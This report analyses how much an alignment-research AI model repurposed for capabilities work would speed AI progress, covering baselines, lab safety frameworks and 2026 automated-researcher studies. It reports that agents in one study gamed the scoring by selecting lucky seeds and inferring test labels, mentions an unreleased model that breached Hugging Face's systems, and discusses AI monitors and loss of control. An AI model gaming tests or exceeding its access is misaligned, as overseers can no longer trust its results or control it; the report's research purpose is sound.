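# The marginal capabilities uplift from repurposing an alignment-research model

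## What an alignment-research model is and what repurposing it means

An alignment-research model is an AI system that a developer has trained, fine-tuned or equipped mainly to do alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend and on finding out whether they do. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Montreal non-profit LawZero have all built or planned something of this kind. The usual reason is to speed up safety work so that it keeps pace with AI development. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith fears a period in which large amounts of fast AI labour go into making AI more powerful while safety work still waits on a small number of slow humans.

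But the same system might also be good at capabilities research, which is work on making AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Its owner could then use it for that work, and AI progress might be faster than it would have been otherwise. This report is about how much faster. The answer depends only partly on the model, because its owner already has other AI models.

### The terms, with examples

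OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes a small alignment research project in which the company trained a language model to write critical comments on summaries. People who saw the comments found 50% more flaws on average, and the comments still helped when humans had deliberately written the summaries to look plausible but be wrong. The project was meant to help people supervise models, since they cannot correct mistakes they fail to notice.

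Primus, a system from the Toronto startup Transformer Lab, is an example of AI used for capabilities research (Hemmadi, 2026). Its AI agents search the literature, propose a theory, test it with digital experiments and write the paper. The firm has applied Primus to machine learning first so that it can use the results to keep improving Primus.

The same piece of research can advance both alignment and capabilities. OpenAI counted InstructGPT as alignment work. It took GPT-3, a language model that continued text but often ignored what the user wanted, and trained it on human feedback to follow instructions. People preferred a version trained this way to a plain model 100 times larger, and the extra training used less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3's original training. Getting better answers from a much smaller model is also a goal of capabilities research. The two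 terms remain usable if they classify work by its aim rather than its effects.

A *general model* is a model that can do many kinds of work, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, a workflow and a score to improve. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a harness that lets Claude read a project's files, change them, run the program and look at the errors. The sequence of search, theory, experiment and write-up in Primus is the kind of workflow a harness supplies.

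*Repurposing* means redirecting an alignment-research model to capabilities research through new instructions, a new objective or further training. To repurpose the critique-writing model, for example, an operator could ask it for the flaws in a plan to train a larger model. They could also put it in a harness that scores its comments by how much they lower the cost of the training run, or train it further on records of past training runs so that it learns which plans went wrong. None of this requires a theft, a jailbreak or a model with goals of its own, because the operator chooses the new task and the model does it as it did the old one.

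### From a "minimal viable product" to an automated researcher

In March 2022, Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. He proposed this smaller goal because he thought humans might not be able to find a once-and-for-all solution to the alignment problem.

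Leike argued that alignment research had more promising ideas than people to pursue them, so automating parts of it would let organisations make progress by buying more computing power. In his view, judging an idea is often easier than having one, so a model could propose a hundred ideas, or a million, and researchers could pick out the good ones. The model would not have to be smarter than the best human experts. It also wouldn't need access to the open internet or even full alignment, as long as it sometimes produced something useful. The plan's weak point is that it fails if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI assistance, although Leike observed that human proposals would then face the same problem.

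By August 2022 this was OpenAI's stated approach. OpenAI also claimed that the job needed only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains, and that these should be easier to align than general-purpose ones. Repurposing would be less of a worry if such a system were good at alignment research and little else, since it would then have little to offer capabilities research. But one reason OpenAI gave for using language models was that many alignment tasks come down to language or code, which is also true of much capabilities research. OpenAI also conceded that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned, so even these may not be harmless specialists.

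OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, with four years and 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured to date. Its goal was a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then scale up with vast amounts of computing power. The plan did not use the word "narrower". The team would develop a training method, check the resulting model for problematic behaviour and internals, and test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its techniques caught them. The announcement also called the alignment of superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to apply. Although this was a claim about people, made to recruit them, it fits poorly with the hope that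 an automated alignment researcher would be useless for anything else.

Carlsmith sets a higher bar than Leike did. His "alignment MVP" safely performs all the cognitive tasks in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He also divides alignment research into empirical and conceptual work. He thinks the empirical work resembles normal science, in which researchers run experiments and learn from the results whether an idea worked. Conceptual work gets much less of this feedback, and people mostly have to judge it by reasoning. He is more hopeful about automating the empirical work, and wants to use that automation to help automate the rest. If automation happens in that order, early alignment-research models will mostly write code, train models and measure what happens. That is probably the part of alignment research closest to capabilities research.

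### Three ways to build one

The easiest way to make an alignment-research model is to put a general model in an alignment harness without changing its parameters, the numbers that training sets. Carlsmith explains why this can be worth doing even when the model already has the ability. AI systems do better at tasks on which people have spent tedious, task-specific effort, such as building the right software around the model, and alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work. A harness supplies some of that effort. One such system in late 2026 is Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which the online survey *From Paper-to-Agent to AI Scientist* treats as the alignment field's main example of an AI scientist. An operator repurposes such a system by changing the task and the score.

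A developer can also fine-tune a general model on alignment work, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. This changes the model's parameters, so it keeps any skill it gains when it is repurposed. OpenAI's critique-writer, from 2022, was fine-tuned this way for a single task. A model fine-tuned to do an alignment researcher's whole job still seems to be only a plan.

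The remaining option is to train a separate system by a different method and keep it narrow. The best-developed version is the Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded LawZero in June 2025 to build it. The Scientist AI fits the label "alignment-research model" only loosely, because AI safety is just one of several research fields it is meant to help with. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists it alongside medicine and climate change, and puts at least as much weight on using the system as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems.

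The core of the design is a component called the Predictor. It takes in a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. In the notation of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the Predictor's answer Q(y | x) to a question about statement y in context x should approximate

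P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where P_0 is the probability that the system starts from and D_n is a dataset of n examples. In words, the answer should be how likely y is, given the context and everything in the data.

Two features of the training are meant to stop the Predictor from acquiring goals. The first is *contextualization*. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, and so may pick up human drives as well as facts. LawZero wants to rewrite the training data to present measurements and proofs as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that a certain person made a certain claim at a certain time. The Predictor then has to work out whether the claim is true. The second feature is *consequence-invariance*, which means that nothing in the training may reward the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Separate code handles any actions and checks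 each answer before release. In LawZero's toy case, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The system then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to a harm on its designers' list, compares that with the risk if it stays silent, and withholds the answer.

LawZero describes agency as resting on the ability to act in the world, goal-directedness and intelligence, and aims to limit the first two while pursuing the third. A Scientist AI would therefore do only a narrow range of things, but its knowledge would be as broad as possible. That may be a good trade for preventing an AI system from slipping out of human control, but it helps much less against repurposing. A capabilities team could give the Predictor a statement such as "This change to the training recipe will halve the cost of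 the run", and a reliable probability for it would be very valuable to them. The guardrail would stop the answer only if the designers had included faster AI progress, or something that follows from it, in their list of harms.

One of the three main uses that Bengio and colleagues foresaw for their system in 2025 is as a research tool for building even smarter AI systems more safely, and it is hard to say whether that use counts as repurposing. They also describe how someone could turn the system into an unguarded agent by asking it what to do to reach a goal, carrying out the action, feeding back what happened and asking again. They rely on technical guardrails, security and law to prevent this. Their formal safety argument of 2026 covers only the danger that the Predictor develops hidden goals, and they place deliberate misuse outside its scope.

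None of this is a working system yet. The 2026 argument gives requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm, and the experiments that would test its assumptions are still proposals. In late July LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing resources donated by the chipmaker Nvidia to train and evaluate core components. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) describes a staff of roughly 40 whose immediate goal was a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models; a wholly new model was a "maybe". According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The 2025 plan was also to start with a guardrail, made by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, and to train a model from scratch later. LawZero's first products may therefore be fine-tuned general models,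 while the separately trained kind remains a proposal.

### Uplift compared with what?

Leike's original proposal listed among its main downsides that a system close to his minimal viable product, in the space of possible designs, could plausibly speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment. He reasoned that most of the hours in empirical alignment research go to the same sort of work as in any other machine-learning research. He also replied that machine-learning research would be automated anyway, but the strength of that reply depends on how accurately it describes what other models can do.

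The *marginal uplift* from repurposing an alignment-research model is the capabilities progress an actor makes with the repurposed model minus the progress the same actor would have made in the same time without it. The best result available without the model is the *baseline*. If the model did well when tested on capabilities research, that would show that repurposing is possible, but not that it adds anything over the baseline.

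The marginal uplift from repurposing a model depends on what the company would have achieved without it. In a hypothetical case, a company repurposes its alignment-research model and within a month finds changes that cut the cost of a training run by 10%. If the company's general model would have found changes worth 9% in that month, the marginal uplift is one percentage point. If the company had only its human engineers, who would have found changes worth 2%, the uplift is eight points. The repurposed model does the same work in both cases, so the uplift can't be measured by testing that model alone.

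## Choosing the baseline: what could be done without the model

In the hypothetical case above, the same model gave the company either one percentage point of uplift or eight, depending on what else the company had. Anyone who wants to measure uplift therefore has to decide which alternatives count. Let A stand for everything an actor could use without the alignment-research model: its staff, its own general models, the models it can rent or download, and the harnesses it can put around them. Let m stand for the repurposed model, and let G be the most capabilities progress the actor can make in a given period with a given set of tools. Then

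marginal uplift = G(A and m) − G(A),

where the actor has the same computing budget in both terms. The baseline is G(A).

The computing budget has to be the same with and without m, because running m uses computing power that could run more copies of a general model. The formula also covers a model that is worse than the alternatives but useful alongside them. Suppose a general model would find nine ways to cut the cost of a training run and the alignment-research model would find six. If the general model's nine include all six, the uplift is zero. If four of the six are new, the uplift could be as much as four, minus whatever the general model misses because it had to share the computing budget. Comparing the two models directly would miss this uplift, because it would show only that the general model finds more.

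### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) develops a method for making this kind of comparison for open-weight models. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which these models raise the risk from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. For instance, an open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet. Researchers who test only the model may conclude that it is dangerous, even if a comparison with the internet would suggest that it changes little.

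The method starts with *threat identification*, which means naming the actor, the actor's resources and how the misuse would happen. For example, "the developer's own capabilities team uses the model to look for cheaper training methods" is specific enough to assess, while "the model could speed up AI" is too vague. The result will be different if the threat is a foreign government stealing the model.

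The next step is to describe the *existing risk*. In their example of software vulnerabilities, Kapoor and colleagues point out that attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws, some of them free. The equivalent for repurposing is the capabilities research that the actor would do without the model, or G(A). An inventory of the tools available for that research would include general models, the harnesses around them, and systems like Primus built specifically for capabilities research.

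*Existing defences* come third, and here the method fits less well. Kapoor and colleagues have in mind spam filters, laws and other obstacles to a malicious user, but the person most likely to repurpose an alignment-research model is its owner, who may not be breaking any rule. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm, for example, a model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The only safeguard listed for that level is a set of security controls, which make the model harder to steal but would not stop OpenAI's researchers from using it to speed up their own work. OpenAI's commitment to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards applies only at the "Critical" level, which covers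 fully automated AI research.

After describing the threat, the risk and the defences, an analyst can look for *evidence of marginal risk*. Kapoor and colleagues judged the current marginal risk low for automated vulnerability detection, because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same tools. They judged it considerable for sexual images that people create of others without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but users could fine-tune an open model to depict a specific person and then share it with people who had no skill. An older tool existed in both cases, so its existence alone doesn't determine whether the marginal risk is low. For an alignment-research model, an analyst would look for capabilities results that the actor couldn't get from other tools with the same time and computing power.

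The fifth step is to ask *how easily people could defend against the new risk*. A developer that keeps its alignment-research model to itself can log what staff use it for and withdraw access, which nobody can do once a model's weights are public. But the developer would be restraining itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, partly addresses this problem. Anthropic thinks that developers whose models can automate AI research will probably need an internal usage policy, with controls strong enough that even the chief executive can't easily get around it. However, the purpose of this usage policy is to stop insiders from causing a catastrophe, so it would presumably allow ordinary capabilities research.

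The last step is to state *uncertainties and assumptions*. For repurposing, the most important assumption is usually about how soon the next general model will arrive and how good it will be.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also note that the method can't account for dangers nobody has thought of and offers no way to weigh risks against benefits. The second limit is serious for an alignment-research model, since its owner built it for the benefits.

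### Whose baseline?

Because A lists what one actor can use, the same model has a different uplift for each actor. The table extends the earlier example, in which the repurposed model helps cut the cost of a training run by 10%. All its figures are illustrative assumptions.

| Actor | Best alternative | Saving without the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own unreleased general model | 9% | 1 point |
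| A rival developer | The rival's own general model | 8% | 2 points |
| An outsider with money | Paid access to a released model | 6% | 4 points |
| An outsider without it | An open-weight model | 4% | 6 points |

Actors with the weakest alternatives have the most to gain, but they could use the model only if they stole it or the developer released it or rented it out. They may also lack the computing power to make much use of what they find. A large uplift for an outsider who is far behind helps that outsider catch up but doesn't improve the most advanced AI systems. A small uplift for the developer could improve those systems, so a one-point uplift for the developer may matter more than a six-point uplift for someone else.

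The developer's baseline is also the hardest to observe, because the developer may not have released its best general model. In August 2026 OpenAI had at least two unreleased models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. One was Astra, which OpenAI thought might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity ability. The other had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached that level. An unreleased model counts towards the developer's baseline as long as the developer can use it, but not towards outsiders' baselines.

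Anyone who judged OpenAI's baseline that August by its released models would probably have set it too low and overestimated the uplift from repurposing. Assuming that OpenAI had full use of its internal models could have led to the opposite mistake, because the company had paused a significant number of research workloads related to Astra or cybersecurity until they could meet a tougher security standard. Such a pause lowers the baseline while it lasts, since even the affected model's owner can't fully use it. If the company's alignment-research model stayed in use during the pause, repurposing it would bring more uplift than usual, at a time when the company had decided to be careful.

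Outsiders get some information about internal models. Anthropic has committed to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses much greater risks from automated research or serious misalignment than the models it has already analysed. But it may redact parts of its risk reports, and a model can raise the baseline without being dangerous enough to require an analysis.

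The baseline also changes over time. Suppose, again for illustration, that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months. An outsider who steals an alignment-research model that matches today's best closed model at capabilities research would have an advantage for about four months, until an equally good model is free to download. The developer's uplift would also shrink once it had its next general model. An estimate of uplift therefore needs a date and a period, and the amount of uplift depends partly on how much the actor can do before the advantage ends.

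### Would it happen anyway?

If general models keep catching up, an alignment-research model may never add much. Leike made a similar argument when he replied that AI would automate machine-learning research anyway. He thought the main obstacle was the models' ability and concluded that, if so, work on a minimal viable product for alignment would not change the overall rate of AI progress.

In the notation above, Leike concludes that G(A and m) equals G(A). This holds if, for any useful capabilities work the alignment-research model can do, the same actor has a general model that can do it equally well at a similar cost. That's quite plausible when the alignment-research model is just a general model in an alignment harness, because the developer then has the same underlying model either way, and any uplift has to come from the harness. People are also automating capabilities research on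 purpose, as Transformer Lab did with Primus.

Even if general models would eventually automate some part of capabilities research, the alignment-research model might do so sooner. If general models would do it in December and the alignment-research model can do it in September, the developer gains three months of automated work. Leike's view of the obstacle also matters here. If an alignment team puts in the task-specific effort that Carlsmith describes, and much of it also suits capabilities research, the team could bring automation forward without making the underlying model more capable.

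The argument may also weaken the case for building the model. Leike expected a spillover because empirical alignment research is so similar to other machine-learning research, but that similarity should also make a general model a good substitute for the special one in alignment research. If the special model adds nothing to capabilities research because general models can do the job, it may not add much to empirical alignment research either. A developer could answer that its model is better only at the parts of alignment research that have no counterpart in capabilities research, which would be a good answer if tests confirmed it. But the developer can't fairly assume stronger alternatives when estimating the risks than when estimating the benefits.

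Even if Leike is right, it follows only that the model doesn't speed up AI progress, not that the situation is safe. Some alignment problems may need a certain amount of calendar time no matter how much automated labour goes into them. If so, fast automated research in every field leaves less time for those problems. Someone at the company would still have to decide how much of the automated labour goes to alignment.

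*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues against this whole way of reasoning. It responds to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had defended his field's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training behind InstructGPT. Christiano argued that RLHF's growing commercial importance also made it more certain that others would have developed it. He expected accidental contributions from safety research to be a small part of total capabilities progress, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, and because adding more people to the same problem at the same time brings diminishing returns.

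Conjecture replies that useful ideas can go unexploited for a long time. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers from a language model by having it reason in steps. A small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about the technique a few years before it became widely known and AI companies began training models to use it. A baseline that assumes a rival would have found the same idea therefore needs evidence about that rival, since what looks obvious to one group may not be obvious to anyone else.

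Conjecture also argues that because progress is roughly exponential in its early phase, a small gain now has large effects later. This is partly right. If capabilities grow exponentially, a permanent 5% gain creates an absolute gap that keeps growing, but it brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time. Assuming capabilities double each year, that is ln(1.05)/ln(2) years, or about 26 days. The effect would be larger if faster progress also sped up later research, and smaller if others soon found the same improvement.

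Conjecture's strongest point is that if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, their small accelerations would add up. If ten groups each contributed a separate 5% gain, the milestones would arrive more than eight months earlier. If all ten found the same gain, the milestones would still arrive only 26 days earlier. So the less the groups' discoveries overlap, the stronger the objection is.

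Christiano's defence is weaker for repurposing than it was for RLHF. An owner who repurposes a model *is* trying to speed up capabilities research. Automated researchers also need not remain a small fraction of the workforce, since their number grows with the computing power used to run them. His point about diminishing returns still applies, because a company that already has thousands of copies of a general model working on capabilities may gain little from adding a similar model to the same problems.

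### Mistakes in setting a baseline

A common way to overstate uplift is to compare the model with something weak or out of date. OpenAI measures AI self-improvement against how its researchers worked in 2024, and assistance with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Fixed dates suit its purpose, which is to track how much AI as a whole has changed what people can do. But judging an alignment-research model built in 2026 against the 2024 baseline would credit it with two years of improvement in general models.

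Always using the newest alternative as the baseline causes a different problem. If each new model a company adopts speeds up its capabilities research by 3% over the previous one, each looks harmless next to its predecessor, but after ten models the research is 34% faster. Evaluators can catch this by reporting uplift against a fixed baseline as well as the moving one. The moving baseline shows what a decision about this model would change, and the fixed one shows the cumulative effect of a series of such decisions.

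Historical trends can also hide uplift. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for AI progress to become twice as fast as Anthropic would expect and twice as fast as in the best extended period before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without advanced AI tools. This suits a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement. But marginal uplift could still be very large, because AI might be making up for a slowdown in other drivers of progress.

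Some harms have no ordinary baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) first uses historical frequencies and past cases to estimate the risk of a scenario with little or no use of AI, then estimates how much AI adds. This works for cyberattacks, which criminals carried out long before they had language models. Murray and colleagues note that it works differently for loss-of-control scenarios, in which people can no longer control an AI system, because these have no "baseline". They can't happen without AI, so there is no historical rate to subtract. Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their framework.

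An analyst can still compare the alignment-research model with the general models that a company already runs, but the comparison is easy to misread. If a general model has a 1% chance of escaping control in a year, and an alignment-research model has an independent 1% chance, a company that runs both faces a risk of 1.99%. The company could truthfully claim that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one, even though adding it nearly doubled the risk. If the new model replaced the old one, the risk would stay at 1%. A baseline is therefore much easier to defend for capabilities progress than for the loss of control that this progress might eventually cause.

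### When a company's safeguards depend on its rivals

AI companies already use comparisons of this kind to decide how cautious to be. When OpenAI's internal safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider, among other things, the risk that other developers' models already pose. Under the marginal risk clause in OpenAI's framework, the company may also lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 but still applied it to Astra in September.

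Anthropic's policy has made pauses depend on competitors since version 3.0, of February 2026. Under the July version, if Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses its automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures at least match theirs. The policy makes no such commitment if a careless competitor is close behind, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

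Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer, and if careful companies stopped, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, mentions another justification in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

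Companies could use each other's models to excuse the risks of their own. One developer's new model raises the baseline for the next developer, whose model then looks like a small addition. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also both approve the risk report. These rules make the reasoning more visible and harder to use casually, but Anthropic still chooses the baseline.

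Comparisons with rivals also do not measure the uplift to a single actor. A developer whose general models have fallen behind could gain a great deal by repurposing its alignment-research model and still truthfully say that its competitors' systems are just as capable. Those systems belong in the developer's baseline only if the developer can use them. They matter to the overall pace of AI progress if the competitors would have made the same advances at about the same time.

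## Locating the lead: weights, training data, harness or findings

An alignment-research model has a *capability lead* if it does capabilities research better than the baseline. A large uplift would normally require such a lead. The source of the lead affects who else can get it and how soon. A competitor can install freely available software within a day, but a lead that comes from a model nobody else can run may last until someone trains a better one.

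Two studies from 2026, both connected with Anthropic's fellowship programme for researchers, describe working alignment-research systems in enough detail to look for such a lead. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had copies of Claude search for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude search for training methods that reduce deception and nine other alignment failures (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*).

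### Four possible sources

The lead could lie in the *weights*, the model's parameters. If the alignment-research model runs on an unreleased general model, its weights give the developer a lead over outsiders but not over its own baseline. Outsiders can already download open-weight models and pay to use released closed ones, but to match an unreleased model they would have to steal it or train one as good. They might also gain part of its ability through distillation (training another model on its outputs) if they could get enough outputs.

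*Specialised training* on alignment work can put the model ahead of even the developer's own baseline, a general model without that training. A rival could repeat the training if it had the data. Automated researchers produce data that used to be scarce, because their logs include what worked as well as the promising ideas that failed, which scientists usually leave out of their papers. Wen and colleagues suggest using these logs to train future automated researchers. Any organisation that runs such agents can collect its own logs, but whoever runs the most agents will have the most data and can keep it private.

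A better *harness* can get more work out of the same weights. Outsiders can download it if the developer has published the code, and a competent rival can often rebuild an unpublished one from a description. Groups outside the AI companies already run such systems. Arcadia Impact, for example, presents three case studies of its own in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. The developer's capabilities team could put whichever general model it prefers into the alignment team's harness, so this part of the lead doesn't depend on the alignment team's choice of model.

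The lead could also lie in *findings*, the methods and facts that the model has already discovered. Anyone can use a published finding. Competitors can get an unpublished one by rediscovering it or by hiring someone who knows it, and a page of notes may save them hundreds of failed experiments. If a company's alignment-research model has already discovered a cheaper training method, the company's capabilities team can use that method without repurposing the model. The method therefore belongs in the baseline when the company decides whether to repurpose the model, but it counts as an effect of the model when the company decides whether to build one.

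An analyst could separate these sources by giving them to the general model one at a time. In the earlier illustration, the repurposed model saves 10% on a training run and the developer's general model saves 9%. Suppose the general model saves 9.7% in the alignment harness, and 10% when it can also read the alignment team's findings. Then the harness accounts for 0.7 points of the one-point lead, the findings account for 0.3, and specialised training adds nothing. The split can depend on the order in which the analyst changes the sources, since a model trained to use a particular harness may be no better than a general one without it.

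### April 2026: nine copies of Claude

Weak-to-strong supervision simulates a problem people may face later, when they have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A small model takes the place of the human supervisor and labels examples, often wrongly. A larger model then trains on those labels. Ideally, the larger model performs much better than the small one and almost as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

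Burns and colleagues introduced a measure of success for this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). It requires three training runs, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes in order. Researchers fine-tune the small model on correct labels and record its performance, P_weak. They fine-tune the large model on the small model's labels and record P_student. Finally they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives P_ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* is

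PGR = (P_student − P_weak) / (P_ceiling − P_weak).

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling, the accuracy it would have if trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. Burns and colleagues often recovered more than half of the gap on standard language tasks when the student was large, but only about 10% when they trained a model to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer.

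Wen and colleagues also used a preference task, in which the model has to pick the better of two chat answers. Their teacher and student were open-weight Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23 with the best one. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

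Each copy had a separate workspace, a forum for sharing results, a store for code and a remote server that scored its submissions. Each also got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as trying interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these directions the copies soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost triple the human result, a PGR somewhat below 0.7. The weights were the same both times, so a few sentences of instruction seem to have raised the PGR by more than 0.25. Wen and colleagues also found in preliminary runs that a fixed workflow made the agents worse, because it pushed them into full experiments before they had tested an idea on a small scale. Anthropic has published the starting directions with the code, so a competitor could copy them immediately.

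The comparison with humans is less informative than the gap between 0.23 and 0.97 suggests. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and had far more hours. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds (the arbitrary starting values of a training run) and kept those that happened to score well, and some worked out correct test labels by changing a single answer and checking how the score changed. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up, but Wen and colleagues accept that unlimited scoring made their test set more like a tuning set.

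Testing the discoveries on other tasks is a more useful check. Wen and colleagues applied two methods that the agents had found on the chat task to held-out mathematics and coding tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

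The team then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training infrastructure. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, it had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The method that reached 0.97 may therefore never have been tested on that infrastructure. One failed transfer with a simple scoring technique is weak evidence that such findings don't transfer at all, but it does make it risky to infer a lead in large-scale training from a high score on small models.

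### August 2026: the Opus 4.8 loop

Chen and colleagues gave their agents a more structured harness. For each alignment failure, four "librarian" agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of methods. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel through the same cycle:

1. The agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, searches the web and ranks a few candidate methods.
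2. It writes a short paper on its first choice, with the training objective and the data, before it has any results.
3. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model, and a second monitor checks that the paper matches the code.
4. The agent trains a small target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the agent posts the result to a shared forum.
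6. A new session begins, with a memory file of what the agent has tried.

A run lasted up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. The target models were open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

"Baseline" here means only the untrained target model's score. The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them got zero overall. Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. The table gives the winning method's score for each failure. For the seven failures that human researchers also worked on, it also gives the time the agents needed to pass the best human idea.

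| Alignment failure | Gap closed | Hours to pass the best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | no human ideas |
| Power seeking | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | no human ideas |
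| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | no human ideas |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) | 26% | 7.4 |

These results held up better than those from April. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods also did better in almost every comparison under Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. Using several benchmarks probably helped. When a team of agents optimised for just one prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and worsened results on a third.

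The harness also rejected any method that clearly reduced the target model's general abilities, which it measured with tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. This check was loose enough that a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, though always within the margin of error.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

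The human baseline came from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in technical AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas, with up to eight hours for each. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

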